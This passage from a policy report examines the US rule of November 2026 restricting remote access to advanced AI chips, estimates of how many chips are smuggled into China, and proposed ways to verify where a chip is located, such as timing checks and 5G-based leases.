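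In the meantime, BIS relies on a broad definition of a transfer. If a data centre switches a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even if the chip never leaves its rack. The EAR already treated a change of end use as a transfer before this rule. The objection is that the chip's owner and location stay the same, so BIS is really licensing a service.

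A court may not decide the question for a long time. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agency rules, so the question may come up only when somebody contests a penalty. If Congress passed the new bill, it would largely settle BIS's authority from then on. It would not show that renting was unlawful in 2024, and defendants would probably cite it as evidence that renting was legal then.

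### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS says it is concerned that China and other countries could use rented chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or shift the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

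Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre is providing, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved and reviews applications case by case.

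Computing power rented by a customer from an unrestricted country can also count towards the limit. Holland & Knight explain that BIS includes it if the customer trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Otherwise a Chinese developer could ask a firm in Singapore to rent the chips and do the training.

The licence requirement can also apply to chips that a data centre already has. For example, an operator in Thailand might own 2,000 B200s and rent 300 of them to a Chinese company. At 36,000 TPP each, those 300 chips come to 10.8 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence for that use. Renting the customer 40 more would raise the total to 12.24 million, and the operator would need BIS's permission.

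The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could apparently rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule. American authorities can search a site in Virginia or demand its records, but leaving out domestic data centres is still a large omission from a rule meant to limit Chinese access to computing power. The limit does apply to American companies' data centres abroad.

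### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. The National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
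| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An H100 server draws about ten kilowatts, so 95 of them draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

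A customer can do more than small research projects below the threshold, although WilmerHale calls it "notably low". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. With 757 such chips, the most that would not exceed the threshold, the same training would take about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and the largest models of 2026 need far more computing power.

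An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centres", sites that share work and resources as a single system, including over a digital connection. But the limit seems to apply to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, without any operator needing a licence. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run finished models or many small experiments. However, BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites itself.

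### Customer checks, existing services and the exception

BIS cannot see who logs in to a data centre in Johor, so it requires companies selling chips or servers to obtain information about the checks that the data centre makes on its customers. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead, so sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking.

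According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers who ship without a licence must also warn the buyer that it will need one if it later provides restricted companies with computing power above the threshold. A buyer who has received this warning will find it hard to claim it didn't know the rule.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" here, though BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. In practice, operators probably worry most that they won't be able to buy more American chips.

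The limit does not apply to computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese-owned shopping or video app can therefore keep using rented chips to recommend products or videos, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and it may not generate new content. Compliance will be difficult to check, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model.

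### Licences for five countries

The same rule generally requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. This requirement is mainly meant to prevent diversion. None of the five countries was on BIS's 2023 list, and much of the alleged smuggling passed through Southeast Asia. In July 2025, officials had considered a draft that covered only Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The Commerce Secretary can now add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.

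BIS also decides these applications case by case. It considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, so a Malaysian company's chances depend partly on Malaysian officials. According to the National Law Review, no licence is needed if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, products, their TPP and quantities.

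Both parts of the rule can apply to the same data centre. For example, an American cloud company can receive B200s in Johor without a licence if its supplier files the reports, but it still needs permission to rent more than 333 of them to Chinese companies.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS depends on foreign companies to tell the truth about their customers. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a newly formed company in Singapore with a local director and a plausible website, much as smugglers have bought servers. The data centre operator would pass its customer checks to the supplier to keep on file, but the records might be complete and still list the wrong user.

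Renting has weaknesses that smuggling lacks. The customer has to keep paying and logging in while it uses the computing power, so investigators have months of payments and connections to examine. If they find a violation, the operator can cut the customer off, whereas BIS cannot get a smuggled chip back from China. Operators also need a steady supply of new chips, which gives BIS influence over companies that American courts cannot easily reach.

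Host governments could help. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which officials could then compare with the operators' own accounts. The Commerce Department has said it will look for countries that tolerate evasion, and that its responses could include import restrictions and Entity List designations.

The rule will probably be fairly effective against large, well-known cloud companies, which have the most to lose and would find it hardest to hide a customer using several megawatts. It will be less effective against small operators and customers who split their orders. The rule would still matter, because frontier training needs many chips in one place.

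### The cost to other countries

Malaysia has a lot at stake because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, about RM123.5 billion ($30 billion). Samuel Tan, a property consultant quoted by The Straits Times, said that investors in Johor had become more selective but had not left. The newspaper also spoke to a project manager who had quit a China-linked computing firm in Johor a month before the rule and was glad to have left.

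Malaysia's shortages are another reason for caution. In July 2026, four months before the American rule appeared, S&P warned of a $20 billion funding gap there and too little electricity and water. Johor's operators may find other customers for their chips. As Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, the rule doesn't ban American chips from data centres in allied countries, and those with few Chinese customers may lose little more than time spent on paperwork.

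The objection is stronger for locally owned companies in the five countries. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence to buy chips, while a nearby American competitor can receive them as soon as its supplier is ready to report the sale. BIS has a security reason for the difference, since it can investigate an American parent more easily. But the rule also gives American companies a commercial advantage in countries whose cooperation BIS needs.

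### Will Chinese companies turn to Chinese chips?

The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. People who make this argument usually say that Chinese developers who lose access to Nvidia's chips will switch to Huawei's, write software for them, and give Huawei the revenue to improve them. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this view, since it loses sales if cloud companies in Southeast Asia lose their Chinese clients, but the mechanism is plausible.

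Chinese companies already had strong reasons to develop their own chips, because the United States has restricted direct sales since 2022, and the November rule adds to those reasons. They would have had less reason to hurry to secure capacity abroad before the rule came out if Chinese chips were readily available and nearly as good. That hurry suggests that losing rented chips will hurt Chinese developers in the short run, but it is weak evidence of how far Huawei will have caught up in five years.

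Chinese developers can still legally rent American chips below the threshold, and the United States has licensed limited sales of H200s to China. The January 2026 terms in the Federal Register require recipients of those chips to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Operators outside China may also hesitate to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend processors could violate US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A cloud company in Johor that switched to Huawei to keep its Chinese customers could lose all access to American technology. The push towards Chinese chips is therefore likely to be strongest inside China, where BIS has the least power to discourage it.

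## Estimates of how many chips get through

Nobody has counted the restricted chips in China, so researchers infer the number from smuggling cases, Chinese dealers' claims about their sales, customs statistics and public purchase notices. These estimates mostly cover chips and servers that physically reached the country and leave out the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent in places like Johor.

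Chip smuggling seems to have grown quickly after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Gregory Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before then, but that industry sources had described large H100 operations by early 2024.

### Counting the sellers

Later estimates build on one published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS describes this as an extrapolation from known cases.

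The method multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Much of the data came from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reuses this part of the model and gives the inputs as 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints, which suit such skewed figures better than ordinary averages, are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips, close to the CNAS median.

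The number of dealers is fairly well supported, but the top of the range for sales per dealer is almost 60 times the bottom. Dealers talking to reporters may exaggerate, and several shops may be advertising the same stock. The CNAS model's 90% range, as reproduced by Epoch AI, runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips, so the median is not very informative on its own.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought China the computing power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI measures chips in "H100-equivalents", based on their speed in dense 8-bit calculations, because one B200 does the work of more than two H100s.

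The researchers made two estimates of the same flow, one based on resale and one on diversion. For the resale estimate, they used dealers and sales, much as CNAS had, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gave a median of 700,000. For the diversion estimate, they listed the known allegations, discounted them for errors and scaled them up for undiscovered cases, which gave 530,000.

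The listed allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two cases account for almost 90% of that. The Super Micro case contributes 141,000, assuming all $2.5 billion of servers went to China. Prosecutors specified only $510 million but alleged that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so the model uses a range from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

Megaspeed contributes another 111,000. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of these may have been new deliveries. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block* describes shipping records for more than $800 million of hardware that reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026.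 Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the diversion, partly because studies of tax evasion suggest a similar rate, and gives a range of 10% to 80%. For example, counting three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, then subtracting a fifth for bad reporting, leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents. If this is a quarter of the true flow, the total is about 610,000. At a detection rate of 80% the total is 190,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Those last two figures are very close to the ends of Epoch AI's range for diversion, so most of the uncertainty could come from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

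Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | CNAS | Zakaria | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

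The three estimates agree quite well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same source. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes smugglers moved better chips. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s made up about 83% of the 2024 flow, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, and assumes that roughly half of the 2025 flow was Blackwell chips.

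Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. On 30 April 2026 it added its smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents to the database behind that figure. That amount is about 3% of the world total, so including it would raise China's share to roughly 8%.

### Press totals and customs records

In the best-known press estimate, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months to July 2025. The United States had just restricted the H20, so Chinese buyers had more reason than usual to turn to the black market. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, at roughly $42,000 each including the dealers' mark-up. A full year at that rate would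 bring in 96,000 chips, about a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. This annual figure is unreliable because reporters see only part of the market and the quarter was unusual.

In November 2026 The Information published a much larger figure, 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify it. According to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia*, the total includes $4.6 billion of imports through Megaspeed and $2 billion through Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix is Megaspeed's subsidiary, so the two sums may overlap. The total also seems to count all of Megaspeed's imports as having gone to China, which is hard to reconcile with the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. If the figure is right, this one network moved nearly as much computing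 power as all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

Customs statistics provide a way to estimate smuggling without guessing a detection rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because exporters may have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs, but importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. At the Super Micro server price given by Taiwanese prosecutors, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 10,000 servers, containing about 82,000 chips in total.

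Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Countries value goods differently, and goods that pass through a free-trade zone may never enter the export figures. The customs codes are also too broad to separate AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware points out. Still, at least one Malaysian seizure fits the smuggling explanation. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 AI servers declared as electric components. Malaysia would not have recorded them as servers if they had got through.

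### Chinese purchase records

Buying restricted chips is legal in China, so public institutions there often name them in tender notices. Reuters' *China’s military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* found more than 100 tenders for A100s in early 2024, mostly for small batches. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is under US export restrictions, had bought six A100s. C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

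The latest review covers 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known company in the same province. The university does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

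Tender notices are good evidence that an institution bought a chip but poor evidence of how the chip entered China. In *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*, Reuters could not determine whether resellers were using stock from before the 2023 rules, and Nvidia said the products had been widely available until then. There is similar uncertainty about the H200, because the United States began licensing some sales to China in January 2026. A dealer might have imported the university's two chips legally and then sold them to a buyer who was not allowed to have them.

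The H100 is the clearest case because, as Allen points out, it has never been legally available in China. The Insider's *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*, a Russian account of the 2026 review, says that Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September. Somebody must have brought those chips in without the licence they needed, even if it was not the university's supplier.

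The quantities are tiny compared with the modelled totals, and C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the flow. Private companies do not publish tenders, and C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Its trade data, which has the same limitation, shows 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025. A few large deals can evidently add up to more than years of small ones, so a count of university purchases is a poor guide to the total.

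### A floor from the court cases

The criminal cases allow a rough minimum that needs no assumption about undetected smuggling.

| Case | Value that allegedly reached China |
|---|---|
| Super Micro, April to May 2025 | $510 million |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million |
| Keelung, 74 servers | $40 million |
| Operation Gatekeeper | $40 million |
| Total | $890 million |

The Keelung value comes from GZERO Media. The Gatekeeper value excludes goods that agents intercepted. Epoch AI's figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China comes from Hsu's plea agreement. Hsu paid about $22,500 per chip in his first deal.

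The 27 servers in the Earthmade indictment cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 a chip if each server held eight. At that price, $890 million would buy about 25,000 chips.

The $35,000 includes each chip's share of the whole server, which is right because the $890 million is also for servers. Hsu's $22,500 was the price per chip on a bare baseboard. Dividing by it would give almost 40,000 chips, which is too many because some of the $890 million paid for other server parts. The newest servers would give a lower count. The 74 in the Keelung case cost about $540,000 each, or $68,000 a chip, and at that price $890 million would buy only 13,000 chips, though much more powerful ones.

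The calculation also assumes that the prosecutors' allegations are true and that every Earthmade server held eight data-centre chips, although the indictment includes gaming chips. If juries reject the larger cases, the lower bound drops sharply.

Epoch AI's median for the same kind of count is 466,000 chips, about 18 times the floor. Much of the difference comes from the two disputed cases. Counting the full $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers adds about 57,000 chips, and Megaspeed's missing chips add 50,000, which brings the total to 132,000. The median is about three and a half times that total, and undiscovered smuggling would have to account for the rest. That seems plausible. The Earthmade charges came five months after Epoch AI's estimate and cover about 8,500 chips that were not on its list, most of them allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024. The list was therefore incomplete, but one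 late discovery cannot establish how much smuggling it missed.

### Does leakage defeat the controls?

If Epoch AI's median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. A critic could argue that the controls have failed by any ordinary standard, and that the national total understates the failure. A leading Chinese developer needs only enough chips for its own best model, so the controls can stop most smuggling and still fail to keep chips from the developers who matter most. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a new model on thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not comment.

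The critic can add Nvidia's argument that the controls send Chinese customers to Huawei. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". The United States would then be funding a rival with the sales it gave up, while the best Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's chips anyway.

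The two parts of this argument are in tension, because the more chips smugglers bring in, the less Chinese companies need Huawei's. Both can be true only if a few well-connected firms get the smuggled chips and the rest have to buy Chinese ones. The market may well work that way, but very little is known about the final buyers.

Supporters reply that the controls were never meant to stop every chip. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, told Reuters that the main aim was "to throw sand in the gears" by making it hard to build large clusters. For each shipment, a smuggler has to find a front company, deceive a supplier and pay middlemen. Even by Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling gave all of China only about as much computing power as one American company, xAI, had at the time.

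Chinese chipmaking has not yet grown as Huang's argument implies it would. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Hudson Institute, which favours strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States. These low figures partly reflect separate controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, so the ban on selling finished chips may still have encouraged Huawei. The company said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready three quarters earlier than planned. For now, Huawei produces too little to replace the chips that the controls keep out.

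Leakage is also weak evidence for abolishing the controls. CNAS concluded that smuggling significantly undermines them, but it proposed better enforcement. Critics have to show that China would have had little more computing power without the controls, and they can't do that by counting smuggled chips.

### The figures that would decide it

The smuggled share of China's computing power depends on what the total includes. Epoch AI's estimate of one third is a share of the chips inside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes rented capacity and arrives at a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 24% of that total. CNAS looked only at what China acquired in 2024 and put the smuggled share at 10% of training capacity, with a range of 1% to 40%.

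A high smuggled share can also mean that the controls are working, because the share rises when legal supply falls. It can also fall without better enforcement. The United States has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times, and delivering them all would shrink the smuggled share considerably. China's total computing power relative to other countries' is a more useful measure. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States. This favours supporters of the controls, although some of the difference would exist without them.

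AI chips cost more in China than in the United States, which shows that they are still scarce there. If leakage had made the controls irrelevant, an H100 would cost about the same in both countries. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 or 2 times the manufacturer's price, though one dealer sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%. Shenzhen University paid about $36,000 for each H100, 60% more than Hsu had paid two years earlier, and Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s cost about $61,000 each. Small retail orders cost more per chip than bulk orders anyway, so these two prices may exaggerate the premium.

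At a premium of 50% to 100%, a fixed budget buys between half and two thirds as many chips. That is a real cost, but a well-funded laboratory can afford it. A lower premium would not necessarily mean more smuggling, because the premium would also fall if Chinese chips improved enough for buyers to lose interest in Nvidia's.

Cluster size matters most for frontier AI, but it is also the least known figure. One broker described an order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Another dealer sold a total of 4,800 chips. Both figures are far below the 100,000 or more chips that Heim thought frontier development needed.

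The Super Micro case could disprove the claim that smuggling cannot supply a frontier-scale cluster. If most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to one Chinese company, that company may have received about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with the computing power of about 141,000 H100s. Connected in one place, they would form such a cluster. The claim would still hold if brokers sold the servers to dozens of buyers. Liaw's trial in March 2027 may produce evidence on who the buyers were.

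## Tests of ways to check where a chip is

Estimates of smuggling are uncertain partly because AI chips do not normally report their location after they are sold. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to check it. The published work so far consists of one rudimentary prototype, a computer simulation and a commercial monitoring tool, and it includes no results from tests against an owner who is trying to hide chips.

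### How timing limits distance

The leading proposal checks a chip's location by timing messages to and from it. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signed challenge containing a random number. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time. Another computer nearer the server cannot answer for the chip without the key.

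Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The message has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200,000 km a second × answer time ÷ 2

An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server, however good the equipment. Even a radio signal travelling in a straight line at the speed of light would take 25 milliseconds to make the round trip.

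A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive because a busy network or the owner can add delay. The method can therefore let an owner show that a chip is where it should be, and give officials a reason to investigate chips that repeatedly fail or never answer. It cannot find a smuggled chip in Shenzhen.

The test must be more precise for sites closer to China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a server in Singapore can give a chip in Johor plenty of time to reply and still rule out China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A signal takes about 1.4 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, and ordinary internet delays could easily be longer than that.

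### Methods that could be ready within a year

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten ways to check compliance that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce in about a year. Timing is one of the six that concern location. Chip makers would first update the chips' firmware, the basic software built into them, so it could handle the timing challenges securely. They would then set up landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check.

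The firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates much less, under $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance with several dozen servers. Both estimates rely on the same earlier analysis by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, so the gap between them suggests how rough they are. Even the highest is small for Nvidia, which made $2.4 billion in a single quarter of 2026 selling less advanced chips to China.

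Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already exists for the H100, but they give no measurements from it. They rate the method's effectiveness as "high", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced, state-linked buyers. The rating is their judgement, not a test result, and it looks generous. They acknowledge that an opponent might manipulate the network or take control of a landmark server. As partial remedies, they suggest more landmarks and a register of where each chip should be.

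Timing also works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot reveal diversion during shipping or storage. In the Super Micro case, the dummy servers could not have responded to a challenge, but Company-1 could have said that its servers were still in their boxes. Officials would need a deadline for switching on new chips, or another way to check chips in storage.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access needed | Can it cover chips in storage? |
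|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | High | Not invasive | No |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Yes |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | Yes, but easier to stage |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Yes |

The ratings are from Avellar and Grunewald, who treat fixed cameras and guided video tours as separate methods. The last column follows from how each method works.

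### Inspections, returned chips and serial numbers

An inspector needs to know which chips a site should hold. BIS has licence applications and export declarations, but these show what suppliers shipped over time rather than what is in the building today. BIS already requires one group of approved data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could extend this requirement to others. They also suggest that inspectors switch on some of the chips and confirm their identities electronically.

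Video costs less, but the company being inspected controls what happens in front of the camera. It might also replace the live feed with AI-generated video. An auditor can make deception harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking an employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

One proposal is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. BIS would check the chips and return them, perhaps lending replacements in the meantime. Data centres already swap out faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American computing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

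If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 22 chips has about a 90% chance of including at least one that it no longer has (1 − 0.9²²). The owner might explain away one late parcel, but several would justify an inspection. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a substitute chip, so the scheme might start with a few countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

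All these checks would work better with a central register of serial numbers and owners. Ansari thinks a register is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips this advanced in 2023. Recording a chip when it leaves the factory is relatively easy, but keeping the entry correct after a Malaysian reseller sells the chip to an Indonesian company requires help from both firms and probably both governments.

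Inspectors can also miss anything outside the declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using a wider range of information about each country.

### A 5G radio inside the chip's package

In the ordinary timing method, the chip's answer passes through the owner's computer and the internet, which both add delays that vary from one answer to the next. The verifier therefore has to set a time limit long enough for the slowest answer from a chip that hasn't been moved. Someone who has moved a chip can use the spare time to relay its messages over fibre to an approved site, so that the chip appears to be there. Each spare millisecond is enough for about 100 km of fibre.

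Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, try to reduce that spare time with a design called 5G CATS. They would put a 5G radio, a cryptographic processor and a lock in the same sealed package as the AI chip. Each approved data centre would have a private 5G cell, run by a licensed telephone company rather than the chips' owner. The verifier would send challenges at random times over a 5G service that has shorter and steadier delays than ordinary 5G and is intended for uses such as remote surgery.

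The chip's answer includes the identity of the cell it is using, and the verifier compares this with the phone company's records. If everything matches, the chip receives a short "lease" that lets it keep computing. If a check fails, the chip stops when its lease runs out and starts again after the next successful check.

The design assumes that the owner controls the building, its power, its network and all the software on the host computer, which is realistic for a smuggler. It also assumes that nobody can tamper with the chip package and that the telephone company is honest. The assumption about the telephone company may not hold in a country whose government does not want to enforce American rules.

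The engineers tested the timing in a computer simulation of 20 versions of a 5G cell, running 1,000 checks in each. They compared their radio settings with one configuration of ordinary 5G.

| Result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer time | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Time limit, which 99.9% of honest answers meet | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Gap between the fastest honest answer and the limit | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
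| Estimated relay that the gap could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Shortest tested relay at which every answer failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The 260 km figure comes from the distance formula, since a signal can cover 260 km of fibre and return in 2.60 milliseconds. The estimate for ordinary 5G is less reliable because it depends on the two fastest answers out of 20,000. Ordinary 5G performs poorly mainly because a device has to wait for its turn to transmit. A relayed message can often arrive late and still be in time for the same turn, so the extra distance does not lengthen the response time. With a 1,000 km relay, ordinary 5G rejected only 0.4% of answers.

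The verifier can be outside the data centre. In the simulation, it could be up to 1,410 km from the chip and still distinguish the chip from an attacker 3,000 km away who could answer as fast as physics allows.

The leases limit the effect of false alarms. A legitimate chip misses the time limit about once in 1,000 checks, so permanently disabling chips after one miss would disable many legitimate ones. When the engineers applied that rule to their simulated results, it disabled 11 of the 20 legitimate chips. With leases, no legitimate chip stopped for more than one round. A separate rule flagged any chip with nine or more misses in its last 1,000 checks. It caught all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, but only 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay. The engineers set the time limits using the same data, so these results are probably a little better than they would be on new data.

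No hardware exists yet. The simulation had one chip in each cell, 300 metres from the antenna with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, whereas a real data centre has thousands of chips in metal racks. It also left out the check against the telephone company's records and two 5G features that should make answers faster. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore do not claim that a real cell would do better or worse than their figures. The telephone company's settings also matter a great deal. With the longest time slots they tried, the distance over which a relay could go unnoticed grew from 260 km to 973 km.

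The simulation shows that timing could be precise enough to check chip locations in most of Southeast Asia if the radio link performs roughly as modelled, though a site near the Chinese border would need a tighter limit. The simulation does not show that the chip package can resist tampering.

### Nvidia's own software

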